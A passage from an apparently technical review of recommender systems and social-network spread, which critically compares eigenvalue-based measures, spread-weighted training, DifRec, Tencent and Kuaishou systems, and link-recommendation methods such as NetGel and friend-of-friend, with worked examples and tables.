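*Percolation on sparse networks* (2014) compares λ1 with the non-backtracking eigenvalue in a setting where each link independently works or fails, which is equivalent to people sharing once. Both eigenvalues can be used to estimate the threshold, the share of links that must work before a large part of the network is connected. In a random network, simulations gave a threshold of 0.200, compared with estimates of 0.200 from the non-backtracking eigenvalue and 0.161 from λ1. In a network with built-in communities, simulations gave 0.173, compared with 0.167 from the non-backtracking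 eigenvalue and 0.140 from λ1. The non-backtracking estimate is never worse than the λ1 estimate in this setting.

The non-backtracking matrix still counts a post that goes round a triangle of friends and returns to the first. *Assessing Percolation Threshold Based on High-Order Non-Backtracking Matrices* (2016) proposes a further version that excludes these routes. For the SIS model, Masuda, Preciado and Ogura (2019), in *Analysis of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic dynamics in networks*, use non-backtracking routes to better estimate how quickly infections fade. But people in that model can be reinfected by those they infected, and *A message-passing approach for recurrent-state epidemic models on networks* (2015) notes that this has important consequences in networks with very large hubs.

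Expected cascade size measures spread more directly. A researcher simulates many posts, each starting with a random person, and averages the number of people each post reaches. The table compares the three measures on the earlier examples. In the simulations for cascade size, each person shares a post once, with a 10% chance of passing it to each contact.

| Measure | Star with 10,000 leaves | Large ring | Two groups of 50, before and after a bridge |
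|---|---|---|---|
| λ1 | 100 | 2 | 49 → 49.02 |
| Non-backtracking eigenvalue | 0 | 1 | 48 → 48.02 |
| Expected cascade size | 101 | 1.2 | 49 → 54 |

The non-backtracking eigenvalue corrects the errors for the star and the ring, but the bridge hardly changes it. The bridge does clearly change the expected cascade size. A simulation can also make repeated exposures count for less, as they do on Digg, or for more.

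Simulation requires the platform to estimate the chance of sharing, whereas λ1 depends only on the network. Simulation is also slow. A network of 17,000 people has about 145 million pairs, and testing a new connection between each pair would take many simulated posts. A platform could use λ1 to shortlist connections and simulate only those, but bridges like the one in the table would rarely make the list. It would do better to shortlist some connections between communities separately, and then count how many people each simulated post reaches in each community.

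## Training a recommender for spread as well as accuracy

Wu and Chockchowwat proposed training a recommender for spread as well as accuracy, and tested the idea on Yelp data, measuring spread by λ1. λ1 rose and accuracy fell, but flaws in the experiment make it hard to tell how much of either change came from training for spread.

### Yelp against four artificial networks

Their data covered 17,237 users, 129,455 links between them, and 37,378 businesses. To see whether the network had room for improvement, they compared its largest connected part, which had 17,138 users, with four artificial networks of the same users.

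| Network | Links | λ1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 129,455 | 80.42 |
| A few hubs linked to everyone | 129,455 | 357.53 |
| New links favour well-connected users | 137,040 | 43.54 |
| Ring, with links to the nearest neighbours | 129,455 | 16.18 |
| Random links | 129,455 | 16.16 |

In the ring and the random network, λ1 is close to the average number of contacts, about 15. Yelp's λ1 is five times as high, mainly because a few users have extremely many friends.

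The hub network reaches 357.53 by linking seven users to everybody and an eighth user to about half the others. Nearly everyone else would have only those seven or eight contacts, so it has the same weakness as the star described earlier, and no platform would want to copy it.

Wu and Chockchowwat also added to the Yelp network the 10,000 links that would raise λ1 the most, and λ1 roughly doubled. But users may not want the links that are best for spread, so the researchers looked for a way to combine spread with predictions of what each user would like.

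### A weight on each error

They used DiffNet, the model described earlier that blends each user's vector with those of friends. Before blending, DiffNet combines each user's and each business's vector with information from the text of Yelp reviews. Afterward, it adds the average vector of the businesses the user has liked. A business's score is the dot product of the resulting user vector and the business's vector. If Ana's blended vector is (0.5, 0.2) and the businesses she likes average (0.3, 0.1), her final vector is (0.8, 0.3). A noodle bar with the vector (0.6, 0.4) then scores 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60.

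Wu and Chockchowwat left this structure alone and changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Let *y* be 1 if user *a* liked item *i* and 0 if there is no record of it, and let ŷ be the model's score. For each pair, the loss is

½ S (y − ŷ)²

where the weight S is

S = (1 + λ(a,i)e^α) / (1 + e^α), with λ(a,i) = z[a]z[i]

Here z is the leading eigenvector of a network of users and businesses, linked by friendships and ratings. The product z[a]z[i] is high when the user and the business are both central. It is also half the earlier quick estimate of how much a link between them would raise λ1.

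The setting α controls how much centrality matters. When α is very low, S is close to 1 for every pair and the model trains as usual. When α is very high, S is close to z[a]z[i], so each error is weighted almost entirely by centrality. At α = 0, S is the average of 1 and z[a]z[i].

They trained the model for 500 passes through the data at each of seven values of α. To measure spread, they took the social graph of the users in the test data, added a link between a user and a business wherever the score was above 0.5, and computed λ1 for the expanded graph. Ana, for example, would get a link to the noodle bar. They measured accuracy with HR and NDCG for lists of ten.

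### The price of a higher λ1

The table compares each setting with plain DiffNet. It also includes SVD++ (an older collaborative filter) and PinSage (a graph neural network), neither of which was trained for spread.

| System | HR@10 | NDCG@10 | λ1 | Change in HR | Change in λ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DiffNet | 0.3317 | 0.2083 | 58.97 | – | – |
| α = −3 | 0.3044 | 0.1811 | 63.55 | −8.2% | +7.8% |
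| α = −2 | 0.3098 | 0.1792 | 66.28 | −6.6% | +12.4% |
| α = −1 | 0.2839 | 0.1733 | 70.42 | −14.4% | +19.4% |
| α = 0 | 0.2653 | 0.1645 | 71.03 | −20.0% | +20.5% |
| α = 1 | 0.2376 | 0.1455 | 71.09 | −28.4% | +20.6% |
| α = 2 | 0.2113 | 0.1378 | 74.50 | −36.3% | +26.3% |
| α = 3 | 0.2077 | 0.1375 | 77.10 | −37.4% | +30.7% |
| PinSage | 0.3065 | 0.1868 | 60.83 | −7.6% | +3.2% |
| SVD++ | 0.2631 | 0.1531 | 58.63 | −20.7% | −0.6% |

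Plain DiffNet and every setting from α = −2 upwards are on the Pareto front for HR and λ1. The setting α = −2 beats both α = −3 and PinSage on both measures, and plain DiffNet beats SVD++ on both.

The first gains in λ1 sacrifice the least HR per unit gained. Moving from plain DiffNet to α = −2 adds 3.3 to λ1 for each 0.01 of HR lost, while moving from α = −2 to α = −1 adds only 1.6 for the same loss. Between α = −1 and α = 1, λ1 hardly changes, but HR falls by another 16%. A platform that chose α by a weighted sum of HR and λ1 would never pick 0, 1 or 2, because on a plot of λ1 against HR all three lie below the straight line from α = −1 to α = 3.

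Wu and Chockchowwat recommend an α between −1 and 0, partly because HR in that range is still higher than SVD++'s. But a platform already using DiffNet would lose 14% to 20% of its HR, so α = −2 looks like a better compromise.

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the metric. At α = −2, NDCG falls by 14%, twice as much as HR. If accuracy is measured by NDCG instead of HR, α = −3 and PinSage return to the Pareto front.

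Some of these gaps may be due to chance. The experiment measured accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen users and has no error bars. If most users score either 0 or 1, the margin of error on each HR is about ±0.03, which is more than the 0.022 lost at α = −2. Comparing the same users under both systems would reduce the error. The paper also gives two different results for plain DiffNet with the same vector size and list length. One has an HR of 0.3272 and an NDCG of 0.1952, and the other has an HR of 0.3317 and an NDCG of 0.2083. Measured from the lower NDCG, the drop in NDCG at α = −2 is 8% instead of 14%.

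HR and λ1 also describe different recommendations. HR is based on a list of ten businesses per user, while λ1 is based on the user-business pairs that scored above 0.5, or about 1.6 businesses per user. The λ1 figures are calculated as if every user accepts all of those recommendations.

### A λ1 that should not have fallen

The social graph in the test data had a λ1 of 70.47 before the recommendations were added. The reported λ1 was 58.97 with plain DiffNet's recommendations, and it was also below 70.47 at α = −3, −2 and −1. Adding links can't lower λ1, so something else must have changed.

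Wu and Chockchowwat explain that most recommendations attach a new business to the edge of the network, where it has few links. That could explain a small rise in λ1, but not a fall. In the earlier row of three people, linking a restaurant to Ana, at one end, raises λ1 from 1.41 to 1.62, even though the restaurant has no other links.

The most likely explanation is that the graphs with recommendations were missing some of the friendships in the original graph. If all the systems started from the same reduced graph, its λ1 was at most 58.63, the lowest figure in the table. We could then compare the systems with one another, but not with 70.47. The results would show that α = 3 raises λ1 more than plain DiffNet does, but not how either would change the real network.

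### More accuracy for central pairs

A more basic problem is that the weight increases the penalty for errors on pairs of central users and central businesses, whether the predicted score is too high or too low. It doesn't reward the model for recommending those businesses to those users. If Ana is central and has never rated a central pizzeria, the weight pushes the pizzeria's score for her down harder.

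Suppose that people with Ana's record like the noodle bar 40% of the time. The average loss is then

½ S [0.4(1 − ŷ)² + 0.6ŷ²]

This is smallest when ŷ is 0.4, whatever the value of S. If DiffNet could fit every pair separately, the weight would make no difference. The weight matters only because DiffNet has a limited set of numbers to adjust, so fitting some pairs better can mean fitting others worse.

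A direct reward, which Wu and Chockchowwat's weight does not include, would subtract something like bz[a]z[i]ŷ from the loss, where *b* sets its size. The best score for the noodle bar would then be 0.4 + bz[a]z[i], so a central enough pair would cross the 0.5 needed for a link.

### An almost uniform weight

The weight may also have hardly varied between pairs, depending on how they scaled z. The following arithmetic assumes that z has unit length, as in the earlier examples, so the squares of its entries add up to 1. Standard software usually scales z this way.

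The combined network has 17,237 + 37,378 = 54,615 nodes, so the average squared entry is 1/54,615, or about 0.00002. The average of z[a]z[i] across all possible user-business pairs can't be higher than about 0.00002. Pairs with real ratings tend to be more central, but at most 100 nodes can have an entry as high as 0.1, and the product of two entries of 0.1 is only 0.01.

| α | S for an average pair (product 0.00002) | S for a very central pair (product 0.01) |
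|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.882 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.276 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.057 |

Up to α = 1, the two weights differ by less than 3%. Raising α mostly shrinks the whole loss, to about a twentieth of its normal size at α = 3. With the simplest training method, this makes each step a twentieth as long, so the model may not finish learning in 500 passes. Methods that adjust their step sizes, such as the widely used Adam, would cancel most of the shrinkage. Even with these methods, any penalty on large vectors would keep its full strength while the prediction error counted for less, which could also lower accuracy.

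Incomplete training could also raise λ1. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* that recommenders learn which items are popular before they learn finer differences in taste, so the bias towards popular items is strongest early in training. An incompletely trained model would therefore recommend popular businesses more often. These are often central, so linking more users to them tends to raise λ1. HR would fall and λ1 would rise, as in the results, even if centrality played no part in training.

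This can't explain every row. At α = −3, the weight is about 0.95 for nearly every pair, which should give almost the same model as plain DiffNet, but HR was 8.2% lower and λ1 was 7.8% higher. Those differences came from chance, from some other change in the training, or from z not having unit length. If the largest entries of z were 1 instead, the most central pairs could have up to twice the weight of ordinary ones at α = 0 and up to 21 times at α = 3, and centrality would have had a real effect.

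Researchers could test whether the eigenvector matters by training DiffNet with the same constant weight, 1/(1 + e^α), on every pair. If HR and λ1 changed as much as they did in the table, the eigenvector would have contributed nothing.

### When restaurants count as people

Even if the weight worked as intended, it's unclear what the rise in λ1 would mean. The recommendations link users to businesses, so they don't change the friendships between users or the λ1 of the social graph alone. λ1 rises in the combined graph because the calculation assumes that a message can travel from Ana to the noodle bar and on to Ben, but a real noodle bar doesn't reshare posts. The measure would make more sense if the items were other people's accounts, which can reshare them.

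Raising λ1 in the combined graph can also make consumption less varied. Suppose four people have rated a pizzeria, Dan has rated a teahouse, and nobody has any friends on the site. The pizzeria and its customers form a star, so λ1 is √4, or 2. If the system recommends the pizzeria to Ella, λ1 rises to √5, or about 2.24. If it recommends the teahouse, λ1 stays at 2. A system tuned to raise λ1 would recommend the pizzeria, although the teahouse would spread the group's ratings more evenly.

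Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this would often happen with real data. They trained three recommenders on three datasets and put the predicted scores in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. They then computed the table's leading singular vector, the counterpart of a leading eigenvector for a table that isn't square. Its entries for the items matched the items' popularity almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.985, where 1 is a perfect match.

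The two kinds of vector are closely related. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (2025) treats users and items as nodes of one network, whose adjacency matrix contains the table of ratings twice. If that network had no friendships, the item part of its leading eigenvector would be the table's leading singular vector, apart from scaling. Wu and Chockchowwat's network includes friendships, so the item part of its leading eigenvector may match popularity less closely.

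Lin and colleagues treat a dominant leading singular vector as a fault. On data from the Chinese review site Douban, the most popular 20% of items received 86.3% of users' interactions but filled over 99.7% of the places in one recommender's lists. To correct this, they add a penalty to the loss to keep the largest singular value small. Wu and Chockchowwat, by contrast, want the largest eigenvalue of a similar table to grow. The two tables are not identical, but a platform that wants both wide spread and varied recommendations could find that the two goals conflict.

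Wu and Chockchowwat did not measure diversity, so their experiment can't show whether this happened on Yelp. They hoped a higher λ1 would lead users to explore more. Simulations of social feeds suggest that more sharing can accompany more variety or less. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* describes a simulation by Gausen and colleagues in which feeds that matched users' beliefs and feeds that favoured popular posts both increased spread. The feeds that matched beliefs also made what each user saw less diverse.

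In Wang and Chang's simulations, the result depended on how much of the feed the algorithm supplied. With no algorithm, showing users five posts per round instead of one raised the average entropy of what they shared from 0.62 to 0.93, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that increase occurred because, as described earlier, people who share more get a higher measured entropy. But when the algorithm supplied more than 96% of the feed, more sharing lowered entropy, because users were drawing more and more posts from a narrow selection.

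### Leaving out what friends will pass on

A recommender can take account of spread without trying to increase it. *DifRec* (Vahabi, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2015) is based on the fact that a recommendation is wasted if the post would have reached the user anyway. If Ben follows Ana and she is about to repost an article, the system can recommend something else to Ben.

The DifRec example has five users and five posts. User 1's reposts reach everyone, user 2's reach users 4 and 5, and the other users have no followers. The system can recommend one post to each user, who then reposts it. An ordinary recommender gives each user the post most relevant to them, so users 1, 2 and 5 all get the same post. DifRec gives that post only to user 1, whose repost reaches everyone, and picks a different post for the other users.

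| User | Ordinary: different posts seen | Ordinary: total relevance | DifRec: different posts seen | DifRec: total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Total | | 5.0 | | 7.3 |

Nobody is worse off, and the number of different posts in the network rises from three to five. λ1 would be the same in both cases because the follows have not changed. User 2 gets a less relevant recommendation than before, worth 0.4 instead of 0.8, chosen because users 4 and 5 will like it. The post that reaches her from user 1 makes up for the loss.

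Vahabi and colleagues estimate how often each user in a real network reposts and simulate where a post would go. They then forbid the system to recommend the same post to two people if it is likely enough to travel from one to the other. Subject to that rule, they try to maximise the total relevance of each post to everyone it is expected to reach. Finding the exact best solution is too slow for a large network, so a faster method handles one post at a time, starting with users who would bring it to many interested people without ruling out many other recipients.

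Researchers tested DifRec on data from 1.5 million users of the blogging site Tumblr. In tests that reassigned posts chosen by Tumblr's own recommender, DifRec's average engagement score was 129% to 191% higher than that of the best alternative, depending on how many posts each user got. On a random set of recent posts, the gain was 38% to 159%.

These figures don't show that people would engage more. The engagement score adds up the estimated relevance of the posts recommended to a user and the posts that DifRec's own model predicts will reach them through reposts. Vahabi and colleagues set the cut-off for that prediction at a probability of only 2%, and the score counts the full relevance of any post that meets it.

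Suppose Ben would value a post at 0.8, and Ana has a 3% chance of reposting it. DifRec withholds the post and shows him one he would value at 0.6. The engagement score is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, but the value he can expect is 0.6 + 0.03 × 0.8, or about 0.62, which is less than the 0.8 he would have got from the original post. The approach makes sense where friends reliably repost, but on most platforms the cut-off would have to be far above 2%.

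It is also unclear how many users shared in the gain. With ten posts each, 73.9% of users scored above 10,000 under DifRec and 73.5% did under a recommender that used friends' interests, even though DifRec's average was 177% higher. The percentages can't be on the same scale as the averages, because the second recommender's average was only 3,912.

Wong, Liu and Chiang (2015), in *On the Efficiency of Social Recommender Networks*, asked more generally whether a social network can maximize each user's benefit and also spread information as efficiently as possible. They built a simplified model in which recommendations pass from user to user at random, and scored users' experience and the network's efficiency separately. When they applied the scores to Yelp data, they found the network "surprisingly efficient, though not optimal".

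That is a more favourable view of Yelp than Wu and Chockchowwat's comparison with a network of hubs. A network of hubs doesn't account for whether users care about what the hubs recommend, so it sets a standard no site could meet while keeping its users happy. Wong and colleagues also designed an algorithm that suggests friends and selects posts to serve both goals.

### Predicting who will pass it on

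More recent systems estimate how likely particular people are to pass something on, instead of relying on λ1. One reason is that a person's place in the network can be a poor predictor of what they do. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Influence Maximization in User Recommendation*, studied events in a Tencent shooting game in which players invite friends to take part. Players had 50 friends on average but influenced about three people. The correlation between a player's number of friends and their influence was 0.06.

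Their first system, HeteroIR, suggests which friends a player should invite. It ranks each friend by

(chance of a successful invitation) × (1 + number of people the friend is expected to bring in)

Suppose Ana has a 30% chance of bringing in Ben, who would bring in 0.2 more people on average. Ben's score is 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. Ana has a 20% chance of bringing in Cara, who would bring in one more person. Cara ranks first because her score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. A recommender trained only for accuracy would put Ben first.

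The second system, HeteroIM, also accounts for overlap in whom friends would invite. If Ben and Cara would both invite the same people, suggesting both adds less than their separate scores imply. Hou and colleagues compared the two systems against EulerNet, a model that predicts only whether an invitation will succeed. They used data from the game and from Twitter, where mentioning someone in a tweet counted as an invitation. Recall is the share of successful invitations that the top suggestion identified. Spread is the number of people reached, as a fraction of the most that any choice of friends could have reached.

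| System | Game: recall | Game: spread | Twitter: recall | Twitter: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EulerNet | 0.202 | 0.395 | 0.285 | 0.226 |
| HeteroIR | 0.228 | 0.425 | 0.293 | 0.243 |
| HeteroIM | 0.230 | 0.440 | 0.366 | 0.245 |

Both systems improved accuracy and spread, so the two goals did not conflict here. People who pass on many invitations are probably active users who also tend to accept invitations, so expected spread would help predict whether an invitation will succeed. But when Hou and colleagues ranked Twitter users only by the onward spread they would bring, recall fell to 0.250, below EulerNet's.

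They also ran live tests in two events, with 15.6 million and 16.4 million players in the test groups. They assigned whole communities of players to the same group to limit interference. In the second event, the share of invited players who went on to invite others rose from 5.9% to 6.5% with HeteroIM, and the share who logged in the next day rose from 30.6% to 35.2%. The comparison group's suggestions were based on intimacy, presumably how close two friends were, rather than on a model trained for accuracy, so the tests don't show how much of the gain came from counting onward spread. They also don't show any effect on the variety of what spreads, because everyone was passing on the same invitation.

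Kuaishou has tested a recommender that takes sharing into account. *UniShare* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which predicts which video a user will share and with whom. For each video, it adds up the estimated chances that the user will send it to each possible receiver. In a seven-day live test, the number of shares rose by 1.95%, the number of people sharing by 0.8%, and the rate at which receivers replied by 0.5%.

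UniShare counts only whether the sender shares a video with the receiver, not whether the receiver passes it on. To save computing time, the live version considered only the eight people each user had shared with most recently, so it was unlikely to lead users to share with new people. It also looks for videos that suit the receiver's existing interests. In an offline check, the match between receivers' interests and the videos most likely to be shared with them rose by 3.5%. A system like this could increase sharing while giving people more of what they already watch, though receivers may well prefer such videos. Wang and colleagues did not report any measure of diversity.

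*Designed to Spread* (2025) is about creating content that spreads, rather than choosing it. Its score for a piece of content depends on the chance that each person would repost or reply to it after getting it from each other person. To train the model that predicts these chances, the paper treats everyone in the content's audience as connected to everyone else. Unlike λ1, this score accounts for content, but it ignores the real connections between people. A system that chose posts for a social feed would need to account for both the content and those connections.

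A recommender trained for spread would also need to learn how people respond. *Contextual Bandits for Maximizing Stimulated Word-of-Mouth Rewards* (Faruk and Zheleva, 2026) uses a bandit algorithm, like those described earlier for exploration, to learn how likely a recommendation is to influence each of a user's contacts. On data from real networks, the algorithm chose contacts better than methods that did not learn these differences.

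Interference between users, described earlier, is a particular problem in live tests of such systems. A feature that leads Ana to share more may also lead Ben, in the comparison group, to watch and share more. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) models the cycle in which shares bring people back to a platform and some of them share in turn. It derives an equation that links the views a sender's shares produce to the views that receivers get from shares. A platform could use the equation to credit Ben's extra views to Ana's feature, but it would have to check separately whether he was seeing anything different from before.

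## Recommending connections that help information travel

The Tencent systems chose among players' existing friends. A platform can also suggest new friends or accounts to follow, which changes the social graph. When it picks the suggestions people are most likely to accept, it mostly links people who already share contacts, and such links often do little to help posts travel farther.

### Friends of friends

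*Method and System for Maximizing Content Spread in Social Network* (Bhatt, Rastogi and colleagues, 2012), a patent application assigned to Yahoo, describes the usual method of recommending connections, called friend-of-friend. This method ranks people outside a user's connections by how many friends they share with the user. If Ana shares ten friends with Ben and one with Cara, she sees Ben first.

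The method is accurate because people often meet through mutual contacts. If Ana and Ben share ten friends, they probably also share a school, workplace or club, so Ana may already know Ben without having added him.

Ranking suggested connections by shared contacts favours links within communities, where shared contacts are most common. Two people in separate groups with no contacts in common never appear in each other's suggestions, even if a link between them would let thousands of people see posts from the other group.

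### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

Twitter began suggesting accounts on July 30, 2010. The service eventually created millions of connections a day, according to Gupta, Goel and colleagues in *WTF*. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) compared the weeks before and after the launch. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the suggestions probably caused the sudden changes the study found.

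| New follows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 7.7 million | 9.5 million |
| Share that closed a triangle | 72% | 75% |
| Median triangles closed by one follow | 5 | 7 |
| Share going to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer | 75% | 71% |
| Share that the other person returned | 38% | 36% |

Most of the follows people made without suggestions already closed a triangle. If their own habits stayed the same, these figures imply that nearly nine in ten of the extra follows did too. But the number of follows that did *not* close a triangle also rose slightly, from about 2.2 million to 2.4 million a day. The suggestions increased the share of new links that were local without reducing the number of distant ones.

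Growth sped up most for popular accounts. Those with at least 100,000 followers gained new ones about 50% faster than before, compared with about 15% for those with fewer than 10,000. Su and colleagues prove that, in a random network, friend-of-friend suggests an account roughly in proportion to its number of followers. That should raise everyone's follower count by a similar percentage, which speeds up growth most for accounts that had been growing slowly. Accounts with over a million followers had been growing by only 0.1% a day, compared with 0.3% for those with 100 to 1,000. If suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to both rates, the large accounts grow 50% faster and the smaller ones 17% faster. In data from 2015, people were also more than three times as likely as average to accept a suggestion when the account was among the most popular.

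A triangle that includes a celebrity is weak evidence of a closed community, since fans in many communities follow the same celebrity. Posts also travel only one way along these links, from the celebrity to the new follower. Su and colleagues did not measure how the new follows affected the variety of posts people saw.

Their comparison covers only the first weeks. In simulations in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions could spread contacts more evenly among people at first but much less evenly in the long run. These effects could persist after the suggestions stopped, partly because the added links influenced which links people formed on their own.

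### Adding links to raise λ1

Researchers have designed several alternatives that choose links to help information spread. *Gelling, and melting, large graphs by edge manipulation* (2012) examines which links to add to speed up spread, and Chen, Tong and colleagues give a fuller account in *Eigen-Optimization on Large Graphs by Edge Manipulation* (2016). Their problem, NetGel, is to add *k* links that raise λ1 as much as possible.

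Testing every set of *k* links is out of the question, so the algorithm uses the first-order rule described earlier. For a one-way link from *i* to *j*, the score is u[i]v[j], where u and v are the leading left and right eigenvectors. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute u and v, and find the largest number of incoming links and of outgoing links that any node has.
2. Shortlist the nodes with the highest entries in u. The list has *k* nodes plus the largest number of incoming links.
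3. Shortlist the nodes with the highest entries in v in the same way, using the largest number of outgoing links.
4. Score every missing link from the first list to the second, and add the *k* with the highest scores.

The extra places on the lists ensure that enough missing links remain. If no node has more than 50 incoming links and *k* is 10, the list of sources has 60 nodes, so for any given target, at least 10 of them don't yet link to it. Chen and colleagues prove that this shortcut picks the same links as scoring every missing pair, but not that those links are the best possible set, because the rule adds up scores as if each link's effect were independent of the others.

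NetGel raised λ1 more than all five alternatives on nine maps of connections between the networks that make up the internet, with 633 to 13,947 nodes per map. Most of the alternatives did little better than random links. In simulations of the SIS model with 200 added links, NetGel's links also produced the most spread. However, none of the maps was a social network, where people have preferences about whom they connect with. NetGel also has no limit on links per node, so a few central people could receive most of the suggestions.

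### Helping everyone's posts travel

Chaoji, Ranu and colleagues (2012), in *Recommendations to boost content spread in social networks*, looked for links that people would find relevant and that would also help content spread. They aimed to maximize the expected spread across the whole network, while giving each user at most *K* new links from a list of candidates similar to that user.

This problem is hard because two links can add more reach together than separately. Suppose Ivy has no contacts. A link from Ana's group to Ivy brings the group's posts to one more person. A link from Ivy to Ben's group doesn't spread those posts any further on its own. With both links, posts from Ana's group can reach all of Ben's. A greedy algorithm, which adds the best single link at each step, can miss such pairs. In mathematical terms, the objective is not submodular, which means that an addition can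 become more valuable as the set grows.

Chaoji and colleagues therefore simplified the model. A post travels between two people only along the likeliest path, and that path can include at most one new link. The route through Ivy no longer counts, and the simplified objective is submodular. The patent application by the same four researchers describes this procedure:

1. List candidate links between similar users, and give each a probability of 0.
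2. Draw random samples of links using the current probabilities.
3. Estimate how much each candidate would add to the spread.
4. Find the set with the largest total gain that gives nobody more than *K* links, and raise the probability of each link in it by a small amount.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then settle on a final set, removing links from anyone who has more than *K*.

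D'Angelo, Severini and Velaj (2017) explain in *Recommending links through influence maximization* that this type of method is guaranteed to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best possible spread in the simplified model. The guarantee does not extend to real spread. In *Marginal Gains to Maximize Content Spread in Social Networks*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) object that ignoring all other paths can make the estimated spread very inaccurate. They also think it unrealistic to give every user the same number of new links, since some real users have far more contacts than others.

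On graphs from Flickr and Twitter, the links suggested by Chaoji and colleagues' method produced up to 90 times as much spread as existing methods of suggesting connections. That figure comes from a model of sharing rather than from people who received the suggestions. The method also suggests only similar users, which limits how much the extra spread can increase the variety of what people see. If Ana posts about football and the system links her to more football fans, her posts reach more people, but none of them sees a new topic.

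### Helping chosen users' posts travel

A platform may instead want to help particular people, such as new writers with few followers. Corò, D'Angelo and Velaj (2019), in *Recommending Links to Maximize the Influence in Social Networks*, start with a fixed set of users, called seeds, who all have a message. They add a limited number of links from the seeds to other people, and try to maximise the expected number of people the message reaches. The basic algorithm is greedy:

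1. For every possible new link from a seed, simulate the message's spread many times with that link in place.
2. Add the link with the highest average reach.
3. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Here the greedy approach is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reach, minus a small simulation error. The guarantee holds because every new link starts from someone who already has the message, so no new link depends on another to deliver it. D'Angelo and colleagues proved this for a model in which each contact has an independent chance of passing the message on, and Corò and colleagues extended it to a threshold model. For the independent-chance model, guaranteeing more than about 82% of the best reach is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm is likely to exist for it.

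The restriction to seeds matters. *Influence Maximization in Real-World Closed Social Networks* (2022) finds that greedily adding the best link works poorly on a related problem whose objective isn't submodular.

Corò and colleagues tested a faster version on 13 networks, choosing 0.1% of users at random as seeds and adding two links per seed. On the Digg network described earlier, about 560 new links raised the simulated reach from 3,849 people to 14,835, or from 1.4% of users to 5.3%. Most real stories on Digg reached far fewer people, largely because repeated exposure had so little effect, which the simulation doesn't account for.

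The largest gain, on a Twitter graph, is even harder to believe. Adding about 930 links raised reach from 2,861 people to 207,061, or 45% of the network. In the simulation, a person who follows *n* accounts has a 1/*n* chance of passing on what each one shares, so someone who follows only one account passes on everything it shares. This graph has fewer than two links per user, so many users may follow only one account.

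### Eight people and three different links

The three objectives can favour different links even in a tiny network. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan all know one another, except Ana and Ben. In a separate group, Ella knows Finn, Gus and Hana, who don't know one another. Each person shares a post once, with a 50% chance of passing it to each contact. The platform can add one friendship.

| New friendship | Rise in λ1 | Rise in reach, added up over one post by each person | Rise in reach of Hana's post |
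|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | **0.44** | 1.3 | 0 |
| Cara and Ella | 0.21 | **7.6** | 0.8 |
| Cara and Hana | 0.15 | 6.1 | **1.5** |

The figures in bold are the highest for any missing friendship, although replacing Cara with Dan would give the same figures. NetGel's rule recommends linking Ana and Ben, and gives every link between the groups a score of zero. Friend-of-friend also recommends linking Ana and Ben, because they have two friends in common and no other unconnected pair has more than one. In this example, raising λ1 and predicting acceptance both lead to a link that adds little to anyone's reach.

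To help everyone's posts travel, a platform would link Cara to Ella, the best-connected person in the other group. To help Hana, it would link her directly to Cara. The second column changes if Cara and Ella have too little in common to be candidates. When only people with a mutual friend count as similar, the best link is between two of Ella's friends and adds just 1.5, so the relevance rule prevents most of the available spread.

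This fits Garimella and colleagues' finding that links chosen for λ1 did little to connect opposing sides on Twitter.

### The case for weak ties

In 1973, the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that weak ties, such as acquaintances, are especially useful for getting new information. A person's close friends mostly know one another and hear the same news, while an acquaintance from an old job moves in other circles and hears things those friends don't.

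*The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues, 2012) tested whether seeing a friend's post of a web link makes people more likely to share that link. The experiment covered 253 million Facebook users over seven weeks in 2010. When a friend shared a link, the experiment randomly decided whether it could appear in the user's feed. Users shared 0.191% of the links that could appear in their feeds and 0.025% of those that the experiment hid, so seeing a friend's post made them about seven times as likely to share the link.

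The hidden links show how often friends would have shared the same pages anyway. Bakshy and colleagues measured the strength of a tie by how often two people had messaged each other, commented on each other's posts, appeared in the same photo or commented on the same post in the previous three months. When the link was visible, users were 2.83 times as likely to share it if it came from a friend who had left them three comments as from one who had left none. When the experiment hid the link, the ratio was 3.84. Close friends often find the same pages independently, so measuring their influence only from what people share would exaggerate it.

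A close friend's post still raised the chance of sharing by more percentage points than an acquaintance's did, but acquaintances supplied far more of the links in people's feeds. Suppose Ana sees 9,000 links from weak ties, each raising her chance of sharing it by 0.1 percentage points, and 1,000 from strong ties, each raising it by 0.3 points. The weak ties lead to nine extra shares and the strong ties to three. In the real data, weak ties accounted for most of the spread on all four measures, even though a single interaction was enough to count a tie as strong.

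Seeing the post also raised the chance of sharing by a larger factor when it came from a weak tie. Bakshy and colleagues conclude that weak ties spread information people would not otherwise have come across, and so make the information in the network more diverse. The claim about spread has good support, but the one about diversity is less certain because they did not measure the range of topics, and a link that is new to Ana may be about her usual subject. The experiment also hid posts shared by existing contacts, so it doesn't show what would happen if Facebook suggested more acquaintances.

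### Which new contacts lead to jobs

In 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of its "People You May Know" algorithm, some of which led people to form more weak ties than others did. The 2019 experiments alone covered about 2 billion new connections and 600,000 new jobs.

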